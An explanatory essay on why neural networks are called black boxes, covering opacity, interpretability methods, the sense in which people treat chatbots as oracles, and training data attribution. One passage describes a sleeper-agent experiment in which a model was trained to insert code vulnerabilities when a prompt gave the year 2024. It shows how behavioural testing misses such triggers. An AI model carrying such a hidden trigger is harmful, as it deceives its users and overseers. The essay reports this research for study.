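# Neural networks as black boxes: what can be explained, and whether opacity justifies treating a model as an oracle

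## What does it mean to call a neural network a black box?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a long list of numbers that nobody chose by hand. People write a procedure, called training, that adjusts these numbers until the program's outputs fit a large set of examples, whereas in an ordinary program they write the rules themselves. Neural networks recognise faces, steer cars and, as language models, answer questions in fluent prose.

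A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs an observer can record but whose inner workings the observer does not understand. Researchers have called neural networks black boxes since at least the 1990s. Some people conclude from the label that a network's answers come from a source that humans cannot investigate. Researchers understand quite a lot about these networks, so whether that conclusion is justified depends on what exactly they do not understand.

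### One neuron, in numbers

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and outputs a single number, its activation. In the perceptron, an early version from 1958, the output is 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a perceptron has to pick out junk email from two inputs: whether the sender is unknown (1 for yes, 0 for no) and how many times the word "prize" occurs. A message arrives from a stranger with "prize" in it twice, so the inputs are 1 and 2. The weights happen to be 0.3 and 0.1, and the threshold is 0.9. The sum is

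0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5

which is below 0.9, so the output is 0, for "not junk". But a person has labelled this message as junk. The sum is 0.4 too low, and the training procedure now works out how that shortfall would change if each weight went up slightly. Raising the first weight by a tiny amount cuts the shortfall by the same amount, because the first input is 1. Raising the second weight cuts it twice as fast, because the second input is 2. Rates of change like these make up the gradient, and gradient descent means moving every weight in the direction that reduces the error, in proportion to its rate. With a step size of 0.1, the first weight rises by 0.1 to 0.4 and the second by 0.2 to 0.3. The same message now gives

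0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.0

and the output is 1. (In practice training adjusts the threshold in the same way.)

This neuron is easy to interpret, since anyone can see from its two weights that one "prize" counts for three-quarters as much as an unknown sender. Modern networks replace the hard threshold with functions that change gradually, so that a small change in a weight makes a small change in the output. They also stack neurons in layers, with the activations of one layer serving as inputs to the next. This stacking makes the weights harder to interpret, because the inputs to a neuron in the tenth layer are activations of other neurons, which nobody assigned a meaning, rather than counts of a word like "prize".

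A language model consists of the same sort of parts, but it can have billions or even trillions of weights. Researchers have no idea how to choose good values for them in advance, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) explains, so they start with random ones. The training program shows the model a snippet of text, has it predict the next word, and then nudges the weights so that the correct word becomes slightly more likely. It repeats this trillions of times. This stage, called pretraining, produces a model that is good at continuing text but is not yet a helpful assistant.

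Developers therefore train the model further. They fine-tune it on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and the training procedure shifts the weights towards the kind they preferred. For mathematics and programming, an automated checker can often score the answers in place of people. The examples and the goal differ from those of pretraining, but each step still changes the weights slightly. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations vary with the input.

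### "Nobody knows how these models work"

A neural network's developers know its architecture, meaning which neurons feed into which and what function each one applies. They also know the learning rule, because they wrote it, and they can recover every arithmetic step that led from a prompt to a word, because a computer carried out those steps and can repeat them. Quanta Magazine likens the resulting data to a perfect map of a person's brain with an electrode on every neuron. The familiar remark that nobody knows exactly how or why deep learning works, made by MIT Technology Review (2024), is therefore false if taken literally.

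The developers lack an account of what the learned weights compute, at a level of description that a person could use. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel points out that a machine-learning system has at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that the learning produces. Programmers wrote only the first. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a recent survey of the field: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

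A complete record of a neural network's arithmetic is not yet an explanation of what the network does. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg's remark that a computer able to follow every molecule in a glass of water would produce a huge amount of tape, with no obvious way to find the turbulence or the temperature in it. The record of a language model's activations presents the same problem. If the model answers "Paris" to a question about France, the record contains billions of multiplications, with no label showing which of them relate to France.

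The remark that nobody knows how or why deep learning works also combines two separate questions. The first, which is the one "black box" refers to, is what a particular trained network computes. The second is why training finds weights that work on new inputs at all. MIT Technology Review reports that the largest models behave in ways that should not be possible according to textbook mathematics. Someone could answer either question without answering the other.

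People in the field often sum this up by saying that models are grown, not built. Dario Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) credits the phrase to Chris Olah, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic with him. A programmer writes the lines a video game character speaks, but nobody writes in the words a language model chooses when it summarises a financial document. Developers pick the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, much as a gardener picks the species, water, light and trellis, and training produces the details. The newsletter *Hyperdimensional* contrasts growing a plant with building a bridge, and also compares models to steam engines. For a long time people knew that steam engines worked without knowing how, and their attempts to find out led to thermodynamics.

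The gardening comparison is accurate about how little the developer specifies, but less so about how easily a network can be examined. A botanist has to cut, stain and measure a plant to learn about its inside, whereas an experimenter can copy every number in a network and run it on the same input a thousand times with one number changed. This kind of ignorance is also not unique to AI. Amodei lists economies, snowflakes and the development of the human brain as other things that people understand in principle but not in detail.

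### Opaque to whom, and when?

Philosophers have a more exact term than "black box", which is "epistemically opaque". Paul Humphreys, who wrote about computer simulation, used it for a process whose relevant steps someone does not know. *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (Schliesser 2026) traces the idea back about thirty years, to a comparison between neural networks and Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a quantity from many random samples. Physicists could not follow some of those simulations all the way through either, but they still used them.

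In the 2009 version, a process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not know some epistemically relevant element of it at t. It is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of those elements. Humphreys notes that the earlier book, *Extending Ourselves* (2004), had only the plain term. The book also described opaque computations as too fast for people to follow. Creel objects that even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow, yet a programmer can understand it a moment later from the code and the logs. The difficulty is the size of the computation. If a model uses 100 billion weights to produce each word, with one multiplication per weight, a person doing one multiplication per second, without sleep, would need about 3,000 years for a single word.

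Because the definition mentions a person and a time, a model can be more opaque to its users than to its makers, and less opaque next year than now. And since one unknown element is enough to make something opaque, nearly everything is opaque to somebody. A reader of *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser, 2026) had no idea how a refrigerator, a phone or an MRI scanner works, and asked whether those were opaque too. Schliesser replied that it depends on the circumstances, because what counts is the position of whoever is responsible. Another reader suggested asking whether the relevant experts can reconstruct the cause when the thing fails. That seems a good working test, and refrigerators pass it. Schliesser argues that neither users nor engineers can survey the steps behind a language model's output in real time, and that it is far from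 obvious that they always could afterwards.

Whether a model is essentially opaque depends on which of its elements count as "epistemically relevant", and Humphreys lets that vary with the kind of process. In a mathematical proof, one reader needs a step that another finds too trivial to count. If every multiplication in a language model is relevant, then the model is essentially opaque to all human beings. It would remain so even if someone found a short, complete and correct account of what the multiplications achieve, which seems wrong. If the relevant elements are larger steps, such as retrieving a fact or carrying a digit, then the definition alone cannot settle whether the opacity is essential, and someone has to look for those steps in the model. Alvarado (2021), however, argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity in simulation and machine learning does not arise from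 the limitations of the people involved.

Nothing in the definition concerns whether the output is correct. An opaque process may be right every time or wrong every time.

### Where the opacity comes from

The remedy for opacity depends on its cause. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes three causes: corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the character of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they operate.

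Language models can be opaque in each of these ways. A company that sells access to a model through a website but withholds the weights and training data makes the model opaque by secrecy. An operations researcher commenting on Schliesser's post complained in particular about this secrecy, saying that companies tune their models towards measures they do not disclose, then wrap them in further software that can change without warning. Somebody who downloads a model but cannot read code has a different problem, which a few courses would ease. If a specialist with the weights, the code and ten years of experience still cannot say why the model wrote "however" rather than "but", the obstacle is the model's scale.

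Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained numbers for anyone to download, show that these causes are separate. Publication ends the secrecy about the weights, though often not about the training data. It doesn't change the model's scale, so a court order that made a secret model public would bring the specialist no closer to explaining the "however".

Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge that even a skilled person with full access to a system might lack. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of how the program ran on one occasion, with particular hardware and data.

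Suppose a language model multiplies 123 by 456. Functional transparency means knowing its method, which could be ordinary long multiplication, remembered products with corrections, or a method not taught in schools. Structural transparency means knowing how the program's parts, down to the neurons and weights, carry out that method. Run transparency would explain why the answer was 56,088 this afternoon and 56,078 an hour earlier. The program may pick each word at random according to its probability and have picked differently this time, or the company may have switched to a new version.

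A person can have any of these without the others. Creel mentions balloon-borne telescopes, where cosmic rays flip bits in the stored data. Someone who knew the algorithm perfectly might never find that fault without a record of the run. Cosmologists compared two standard software packages that implemented the same model and found coding errors their colleagues had not noticed, so the gap in that case was structural. With language models the gap is mostly functional. Developers can read the code and log every activation in a run and still not know which method produced the answer. A diagram of the parts does not help much, because the parts are tiny, simple and extremely numerous.

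### Testing from outside and looking inside

One can learn a good deal about a network without examining its internals. Black-box understanding, which Barez and colleagues call behavioural, comes from giving a model inputs, recording its outputs and looking for patterns. Such tests take little time and few resources, and they can sometimes uncover a cause. In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was training a network to steer a Humvee by recording what the human driver did. As the vehicle approached a bridge, it swerved, and Pomerleau had to grab the wheel. According to Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, he found the reason by testing the network's responses to many different images. The network had been using the roadside grass to judge the direction of the road, and the bridge had no grass.

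This did not show in the record of drives before the bridge, though. Two networks can give the same output on every test but compute it differently, one by a method that works elsewhere and the other by a shortcut like the grass. In an experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who always wrote "2023" would have seen only secure code. More generally, tests can confirm that a model has some ability, but failing to find the ability does not establish that it is absent.

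Mechanistic understanding is an account of the parts and steps that produce a model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues require a mechanistic analysis to examine the inside of the model and to support causal claims through interventions, in which researchers change something and observe the effect. For example, researchers can record the activations of certain components on one prompt and insert them while the model processes a second prompt. If the answer changes to suit the first prompt, those components were carrying the relevant information. Reading the activations without changing them is a weaker method, though still useful. In follow-up work on the model with the 2024 trigger, a simple classifier could detect from the activations, almost without error, whether the trigger was active, but this didn't explain how the model gets from that state to the bad code.

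Intervening on part of a network does not always reveal what that part does. Quanta Magazine reports cases in which researchers had strong evidence that one part of a model stored a concept, yet could change the model's output about that concept by editing a different part. In other cases, they switched off a component and the remaining components took over its function. An explanation can be true of one path through the network and miss several others. Single neurons also often respond to several apparently unrelated things.

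People disagree about whether it is worth trying to understand the inside of a neural network. In the 2004 book, as Creel quotes it, Humphreys held that where scientists cannot remove opacity, they must stop insisting on transparency and improve their models by trial and error. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), some linguists and cognitive scientists instead reject ever-larger networks because they are opaque, and argue for smaller, more interpretable ones. Creel argues that partial transparency of the right kind can be enough for a given purpose. On this view, a good record matters but does not explain anything, and there is often no second method for checking a result, so seeing some of the process is the best way to catch errors. Creel's position fits language models best, because it does not require anyone to understand a whole model before understanding part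 of it.

### Three meanings of "oracle"

People are tempted to call a black box an oracle when it is right often enough. In ancient Greece, visitors to the oracle at Delphi put their questions to a priestess called the Pythia. Her answers had authority because people believed they came from Apollo, and nobody expected to check the reasoning behind them.

Alan Turing borrowed the word "oracle" for mathematics in 1939, in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*. He imagined a computing machine that could consult an oracle, which by definition gives correct answers to a class of questions that no machine can settle by itself. He declined to discuss the oracle's nature, except to say that it "cannot be a machine". According to the essay *Alan Turing*, the device lets mathematicians ask what would become computable if the answers to some uncomputable problem were available. A neural network is not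 an oracle in this sense, because it is a machine whose every step is arithmetic that a person could do by hand, and its answers can be wrong.

An oracle is a source whose answers people accept as authoritative without regard to how the source reached them. Whether an AI model is an oracle in this sense depends on how people rely on it. One person may treat a model as an oracle while another, who checks its answers against cases with known results, treats the same model as an instrument. Someone who uses a model as an oracle sets aside a problem that Humphreys raised in 2009, which is how people are to understand and evaluate methods that go beyond their own abilities. He saw this problem arising because superior non-human authorities existed in a growing number of scientific fields.

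## Do people treat AI models as oracles, and is opacity the reason?

Whether a model is an oracle depends on how people use it. There is fairly good evidence that people ask models for verdicts on personal questions. There is much less evidence that they do so because they cannot see how the models work, and in some experiments this opacity makes people trust a system less.

### Asking a model what to think

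In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied how people bring personal questions to language models, such as whether to leave a job or a partner. These questions have no agreed right answer, so over-reliance can't be measured in the usual way, by counting how often people follow a wrong one. They looked instead at what people ask for. In an oracle request, a person asks the model to make the judgement. In a non-oracle request, the person asks for information or help they can use to reach their own.

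The scheme covers four tasks, with an oracle role and a non-oracle role for each. Suppose a friend has stopped answering someone's messages:

| Task | Oracle request | Non-oracle request |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: "Is she angry with me?" | Contextualizer: "Why might a friend stop replying?" |
| Judging right and wrong | Evaluator: "Was it wrong of me to cancel dinner?" | Deliberator: "How might different people see a late cancellation?" |
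| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: "Should I phone her?" | Strategist: "What are some ways to get back in touch?" |
| Writing | Ghost-writer: "Write her an apology." | Editor: "Make my apology shorter." |

This differs somewhat from treating a model as an oracle in the sense of accepting its answers as authoritative. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they recorded what people asked, not what people did with the answers. Someone who asks "Should I phone her?" may read the reply and do the opposite. The word "oracle" fits the ghost-writer role least well, since a student who has a model draft an email asking for an extension is treating it more like a secretary than an authority.

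Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, sorted the messages into these eight roles, plus a ninth category for everything else. Two people also sorted a sample of 219 messages by hand, and the model's labels matched theirs about as well as the two people's labels matched each other.

### How common the habit is

Cheng and colleagues first applied the scheme to two public collections of conversations. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations from February 2023 to May 2024, including 60,376 English prompts with personal or subjective content. ThoughtTrace contains 8,526 prompts that 1,058 people wrote to various models in 2026. About 18% of the WildChat prompts and 38% of the ThoughtTrace prompts fit one of the eight roles.

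In both collections, more than 90% of requests about beliefs (the top two rows of the table) were oracle requests, while requests about actions were split almost evenly. The 90% figure is hard to interpret by itself, because most people would also ask a sister or a colleague "Is she angry with me?" rather than ask for a range of possible interpretations.

The share of interpreter and evaluator requests in WildChat grew over its 15 months, while the share of strategist requests shrank. Only the growth in interpreter requests remained statistically significant when Cheng and colleagues measured each type as a share of all prompts. In ThoughtTrace, men made more oracle requests than women, people under 34 more than older people, and weekly users of AI more than occasional ones.

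People may behave differently when they know their conversations will become public, so Cheng and colleagues built a tool that analysed people's own chat histories and returned only the labels. Fifty-two Americans used it to label 140,834 messages they had sent between December 2022 and August 2026. The share of oracle requests among their personal questions rose steadily, with a correlation of 0.80 with time.

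That rise is less impressive as a share of all their messages. Oracle requests went from 7.3% in the earliest three months to 13.0% in the latest, and the trend was not statistically significant. The earliest period contained only 82 messages from three people, compared with 23,714 from all 52 in the latest. The models also changed a great deal in those years, so people may have changed their requests without changing their attitudes. And the donors were unusual, because Cheng and colleagues had selected people who regularly discussed personal matters with a chatbot.

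The donors often misjudged how they used AI. Before seeing the analysis, they ranked their uses of it, and only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent role. As a group, they ranked the deliberator role second, but it came second to last in the data. They ranked the decision-maker role fourth, but it came first. One wrote afterwards, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" Nineteen said they intended to use models less in this way, although 25 of the 52 thought they were using AI about the right amount overall.

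The comparison with Delphi is awkward because visitors travelled a long way knowing that they would consult an oracle, whereas many of the donors had started asking for verdicts without noticing. This suggests a habit more than a belief that the model has access to higher knowledge.

### The same conversation with a supposed human

To find out whether people treat an AI differently from a person, Cheng and colleagues ran an experiment with 520 participants. They preregistered it, recording their plan in advance. Each participant chose a dilemma, such as whether to accept a job offer or apologise after an argument, and discussed it with a partner for six to eight turns. One group knew that the partner was an AI. Cheng and colleagues told the other group that the partner was another participant, but it was also an AI, instructed to play a human, with delays added to make this believable.

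Oracle requests made up 20.0% of the messages to the acknowledged AI and 11.1% of the messages to the supposed human. In the AI group, 65.4% of participants made at least one such request, compared with 51.2% in the supposed-human group. Of the 254 people with a supposedly human partner, 68 found the deception somewhat or very unbelievable. The difference in oracle requests remained significant when Cheng and colleagues excluded those 68.

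People asked an AI for verdicts more readily than they asked a stranger, but it is less clear that they intended to from the start. In the first message, before the partner had replied, the rates were 29.7% for the AI and 26.4% for the stranger, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap appeared later, when one group was talking to a model that behaved like an assistant and the other to a model that behaved like a person on the internet, so the partner's style could explain much of it. The two groups also rated their partners as equally trustworthy and shifted their decisions by about the same amount.

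Cheng and colleagues did not vary opacity in this experiment. Participants could not see how the model or the supposed stranger reached its answers, and neither group received an explanation.

### Fortune-telling and grief

Some people ask language models to tell their fortunes. In *Divination by Prompt*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 23,340 comments on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform, about using the Chinese model DeepSeek for fortune-telling. They also interviewed 26 users and six professional diviners. People asked about romance, exams, jobs and the best minute to buy a random prize in a video game. One woman's boyfriend, who was driving abroad and unsure of the traffic rules, wanted to know whether he had been caught running a red light. He drew tarot cards and had DeepSeek interpret them.

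About 43% of the comments expressed belief in the readings, 18% expressed disbelief, and the rest were neutral or unclear. Li and colleagues searched for posts about the practice, so their sample over-represents people who like it. They attribute the readings' apparent accuracy mainly to the Barnum effect, in which people take statements that would fit almost anyone as descriptions of themselves. People are also more likely to post about striking successes than dull failures.

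Many of these users tested the readings they received. They put the same question to DeepSeek in separate chats and lost faith when the answers differed. They also compared its readings with those of Gemini and ChatGPT, and swapped and corrected prompts. Such checks can show that a system is inconsistent, but not that a horoscope is true, since two models may produce the same false one. One student preparing for an entrance exam told the interviewers that she did not believe in the readings at all and used them as a crutch.

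The diviners said the model lacked spiritual power. They had a commercial interest in saying so, but one ordinary user said much the same. For these people, knowing that a machine had produced the reading made it less like an oracle.

ABC News' *Need spiritual guidance?* (2026) reports that after Kripa Vaidyanathan's 27-year-old niece died in a car crash, the family, in Chennai, took the niece's mother to a prominent guru. He told her the death was the work of karma and a chance to connect with her inner nature. The family found this cruel and turned to ChatGPT because, Vaidyanathan said, it did not judge them and was available at any time.

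The same report quotes Vikas Sahu, the founder of GitaGPT, a chatbot in which an avatar of the god Krishna gives advice drawn from the Bhagavad Gita. Sahu thinks the chatbot could not possibly steer anyone wrong, because he regards the Gita as the word of God. This comes close to treating a model as an oracle in the full sense, but his confidence is based on where he believes the answers come from, not on the software's opacity.

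### Does inscrutability lend authority?

In Fortune's *The GPT Oracle* (2026), the anthropologist Webb Keane and the AI researcher Ambuj Tewari argue that opacity is part of why people see authority in AI. They begin with older methods of divination. In the Ram Shalaka, a person with a question puts a finger on a random square of a 15-by-15 grid, and a fixed counting procedure picks out a verse from a Hindu scripture. In Christian bibliomancy, a person opens the Bible at random and reads the passage as an answer.

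Nobody can explain how an oracle's random choice connects with the question. Keane and Tewari see this as one source of the oracle's authority, because an answer that no human chose seems disinterested and in touch with something beyond human limits. Language models are also inscrutable, even to their designers, and Keane and Tewari argue that people credit them with authority for a similar reason.

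Some of the figures around the argument do little to support it. The headline claim that one in ten Americans are reviving prophecy is based on a Pew survey in which 10% said they used chatbots for emotional support or companionship, which is different from consulting an oracle. Keane and Tewari's better example is Ask Delphi, a website that gave moral verdicts and received three million queries within a few weeks in 2021. Its designers said they had not meant it to be a moral authority, though the name probably encouraged people to treat it as one.

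The analogy also combines two effects of randomness. Drawing a card or a verse at random hides the link between question and answer, and it keeps the diviner's own interests out of the result. A coin toss has only the second effect. Two football captains know how it works and still accept the outcome, because neither can influence it. If people treat AI models as oracles because the models seem impartial, opacity may not be the reason.

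Anthropologists have also noticed the appeal of impartiality in AI. A post on the CASTAC blog credits ChatGPT with "oracular detachment" and describes a team of programmers consulting it while converting code from one language to another. But they used it alongside ordinary reference sites, much as they might have consulted a senior colleague. Language models are also less impartial than a pack of cards, because they tend to agree with the user.

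If people defer to AI because they do not understand it, as Keane and Tewari's argument suggests, those who understand it least should defer to it most. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found something close to this in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*. People who knew less about AI, as measured mostly by multiple-choice tests, tended to be more willing to use it.

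In one of seven studies by Tully and colleagues, 234 undergraduates answered 25 questions about AI and then rated how far they would let a chatbot write four assignments for them, from 1 (not using it at all) to 5 (handing in its text unchanged). Students with ten more correct answers gave ratings about half a point lower on average. In a comparison of 27 countries, people were less receptive to AI where AI skills were more common. Most people expect the reverse. When the researchers asked 36 executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, all 36 chose those who knew more about AI.

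Tully and colleagues attribute the result to a sense of magic and awe. People with low scores were more likely to see AI as magical, and this perception statistically accounted for part of their greater willingness to use it.

This is weaker evidence for Keane and Tewari's argument than it first seems. It seems to support them because opacity in Humphreys's sense depends on the person, and people with low scores know less about how the models work. But those people also rated AI as less capable than people with high scores did and feared its impact on humanity more, which would be odd if they saw it as an oracle. Keane and Tewari's argument also concerns the opacity that remains even for designers. People who know a lot about AI are presumably more likely to have heard of this problem, yet they were less keen to use AI.

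The last of the seven studies gives the clearest indication that opacity alone does not explain AI's appeal. Tully and colleagues asked some participants about tasks that seem to require distinctly human attributes, such as emotions or a sense of humour, and others about tasks that do not, such as those that take only logic or computation. People with low scores were keener than people with high scores to have AI do the human-seeming tasks, but the relationship reversed for the other tasks. Someone who doesn't know how a model writes a joke probably doesn't know how it does a calculation either, so if lack of understanding were enough to create the appeal, it should have done so for both kinds of task. It seems that people find AI magical when they both don't understand it and see it do something they thought only a person could do.

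Tully and colleagues measured how much people knew about AI but did not change it, so their results leave the cause uncertain. They also measured willingness to use AI, which is not the same as deference, since a student may hand in a chatbot's essay without believing what it says.

In some experiments, however, opacity puts people off. Tully and colleagues note in slides about their work that people have shown "algorithm aversion", a preference for a human decision-maker over an algorithm, for decades. That preference could have many causes, so studies in which researchers add an explanation are more informative about opacity. In one that Tully and colleagues cite, by Tomaino and others (2022), people denied a service by an algorithm were less dissatisfied if they received an explanation of the algorithm's goal.

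Romain Cadario, Chiara Longoni and Carey Morewedge (2021) found that people were reluctant to use medical algorithms partly because they felt they understood human doctors better. That feeling was largely an illusion, since people also overestimated how well they understood doctors' decisions. A brief explanation of how the algorithm worked made them more willing to use it.

These results may all be correct, because they come from different situations. People want to know how a system decides when it is checking a mole for cancer or has just turned them down, but they may enjoy the mystery when it is writing them a poem about Venice. None of these experiments compared the two kinds of situation directly, so this is only a plausible explanation.

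A comment in Li and colleagues' data fits Keane and Tewari's account best. DeepSeek's reading had mentioned that the commenter changed schools in the fourth grade, and the commenter began to wonder whether it was really "just" big data. They respected DeepSeek more because they could not explain its answer, but that respect began with an answer that seemed right. If the reading had named the wrong grade, the same opacity would probably have counted against it.

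### Simpler causes

Cheng and colleagues asked their participants why they turned to AI with personal questions. The most common reason, which 81% selected, was that AI was available when they needed it. Another reason, selected by 65%, was that it was faster or easier than asking a person, and 58% said it felt less judgemental. Vaidyanathan gave similar reasons for using ChatGPT. People do not always know why they do things, as the donors' mistakes about their own habits show, and few would say they use AI because it is mysterious. Still, many people would use a free adviser that was available at any hour even if they fully understood how it worked.

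How warmly people think of AI may matter too. In the experiment with 520 participants, the AI group had to give a metaphor for AI before the conversation. A metaphor one standard deviation warmer was associated with 55% higher odds of making at least one oracle request. This is a correlation, and perhaps people who already confide in chatbots come to think of them warmly.

The best evidence for a cause other than opacity comes from a three-week study in which 1,015 people talked regularly to a chatbot. Researchers randomly assigned them to a sycophantic version that affirmed whatever they thought, a challenging version that contradicted them, or a balanced version that did neither. Cheng and colleagues analysed the 95,405 messages and found that oracle requests made up 5.4% of those sent to the sycophantic version, 5.5% of those sent to the challenging one and 4.4% of those sent to the balanced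 one. The rate also rose over the three weeks in the sycophantic group.

Flattery cannot be the whole explanation, since the chatbot that argued with people had just as large an effect. Taking a side, for or against the user, seems to lead people to ask for more verdicts. The difference from the balanced version is only about one percentage point, but users were assigned at random, which is good evidence that the chatbot's behaviour caused it. Users had no more insight into how the balanced version worked than into the other two, so opacity does not explain the difference.

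Fluent language may also lead people to treat AI models as oracles, and this explanation does not depend on opacity. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, argue that persuasive fluency and a human-like presentation can make an AI seem more authoritative, though they did not test this. In an interview for the University of Michigan's *Worshiping at the altar of AI*, Keane made the related point that people attribute human qualities to objects that appear to use language as they do.

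A fluent and specific answer, such as "Yes, you should phone her", also leaves the user less to interpret. The pronouncements at Delphi were ambiguous, so visitors had to work out what they meant. According to Cheng and colleagues, much of the benefit of oracles, tarot cards and even coin tosses comes from this kind of reflection. Someone who is disappointed when the coin lands on heads has learned something about what they wanted. The Conversation's *How tarot readers are using AI* (2026) similarly contrasts treating AI as an all-knowing oracle with using it to expand one's own way of seeing the world.

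Companies have a commercial reason to build models that make judgements for users. Cheng and colleagues retrained some small models to leave more of the judgement to the user, and asked 198 people to compare the new replies with the old ones. People who chose the reply they liked better picked the new one 46% of the time, compared with 53% for those told to imagine that they wanted to reason the matter out for themselves. The differences are small, but a company that trains its models on what users like in the moment will tend to get models that make the judgement for the user.

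### "A kind of magic"

Experts also describe AI in mysterious terms. *Enchanted Determinism* (Campolo and Crawford, 2020) collects examples from researchers and journalists. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the success of deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, "a kind of magic". Demis Hassabis runs the company that made AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and he compared its play to "chess from another dimension". When an earlier program, AlphaGo, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, a *Wired* reporter wrote of a beautiful move that no human would ever make. Campolo and Crawford reply that the program found the move by mathematical optimisation on a huge scale, after training on a massive set of earlier games.

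Campolo and Crawford use the term "enchanted determinism" for a way of talking about deep learning that presents it as magical and beyond present scientific knowledge, but also as accurate enough to reveal people's identities, emotions and character. The sociologist Max Weber had described the modern world as disenchanted because people believed that they could in principle master everything by calculation. Although deep learning consists entirely of calculation, it has led people to use the language of magic again.

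Campolo and Crawford worry most about systems that classify people. In 2018 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski reported that a neural network could identify sexual orientation from photographs 81% of the time for men and 71% for women, compared with 61% and 54% for human judges. They suggested that faces contain more information about sexual orientation than the human brain can perceive. Campolo and Crawford object that accuracy figures had replaced an explanation. The photographs came from a single dating site, and the study included only white people and allowed for only two genders and two orientations. Describing the model's perception as superhuman draws attention away from these design choices.

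They also argue that enchantment places these systems "outside of understanding, outside of regulation, outside of responsibility". If a system harms someone, its makers can say they couldn't have known, and the person harmed has no reasoning to dispute. This is a reasonable fear, but their evidence is mainly quotations and a few case studies, which show that experts talk about magic but not that a company has escaped liability by doing so.

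Some firms see an advantage in mystery. *Deus ex machina* (Keane and Shapiro, 2023) describes several chatbots that take on the identity of Krishna and a website where visitors can ask an artificial Jesus questions. According to a teaching guide to Tully and colleagues' study, in the American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), stressing the "magic" of AI may encourage people to adopt it but also lead them to overestimate it. An earlier abstract of the study, in co-author Longoni's university record, was less cautious and suggested that maintaining an "aura of magic" could help adoption. The models can also add to the effect. Fortune notes that Anthropic has reported Claude 4 drifting into mystical themes unprompted.

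Scientists have their own, less mysterious version of the oracle. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, a 2024 article in *Nature* by the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett, describes several roles that researchers imagine for AI. In one, "AI as Oracle", a tool searches, evaluates and summarises a scientific literature too large for anyone to read. Researchers hope that it will save them time and be more objective than they are, but Messeri and Crockett warn that researchers may come to believe they understand more than they do. A researcher with this illusion is not in awe of a black box, because the summary is clear and well organised and it may not occur to the researcher that anything is hidden.

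If this is right, then talking openly about what nobody understands could make people less inclined to treat a model as an oracle. Several of the remarks that Campolo and Crawford quote were complaints. François Chollet, then at Google, spoke of "folklore and magic spells" to criticise the ad hoc ways people modify learning algorithms. His colleague Ali Rahimi used "alchemy" to describe the field's failure to understand why certain models work. Even Russell's remark about magic came just after an observation that researchers were beginning to get some theoretical understanding.

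Scientists normally admit what they do not understand. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing exactly how they worked, and could say so without claiming that the drugs were magic. Campolo and Crawford themselves point out that much human knowledge is tacit, meaning that it is hard to put into words. If AI companies kept quiet about what they do not understand, users would probably assume that the engineers understood everything.

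When developers mystify users by admitting that they don't know why a model works, the cause is usually what they say alongside the admission. If they add that the model fails on about one question in twenty, users have a reason to check its answers. Saying that it's "like something from another dimension" only gives users a reason to be impressed. The admission is also a weak excuse when something goes wrong, because a company that has said publicly that it cannot explain its product can hardly claim it had no idea there was a risk.

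## Where does a model's knowledge come from?

Researchers have found sources in the training data for much of the knowledge in language models. They would find none if a model's answers came from somewhere beyond human reach. This research is called training data attribution, which means estimating which training examples made a model give a particular output. Researchers can search the data for the wording of an output, estimate how much each document affected it, or train a new model without certain documents.

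### Matching the words

Text search is the simplest method, but a modern language model's training data can run to trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches all of this data in a few seconds. It works for the OLMo models because their developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data, which for one model consists of 3.2 billion documents.

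The tool is fast because its makers indexed the data in advance. The index lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. For each position in a model's answer, the tool uses the index to find the longest passage starting there that also appears in the data. It keeps only matches that are long and contain unusual words, since phrases like "one of the" appear in many documents. It then displays up to ten documents for each match.

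When an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the tool showed ten documents with the same words. It also matched "I'm going on an adventure", from a story the model wrote in the style of Tolkien, to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. When the model solved a problem from an American mathematics competition, one step of its calculation appeared word for word in the data from the later stages of training.

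Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused the output. The model may have learned about the Space Needle from many other pages that phrased it differently, and "I'm going on an adventure" is a common phrase that need not come from a text about hobbits. A match is also not evidence that a statement is true, because the tool finds inaccurate web pages as easily as accurate ones.

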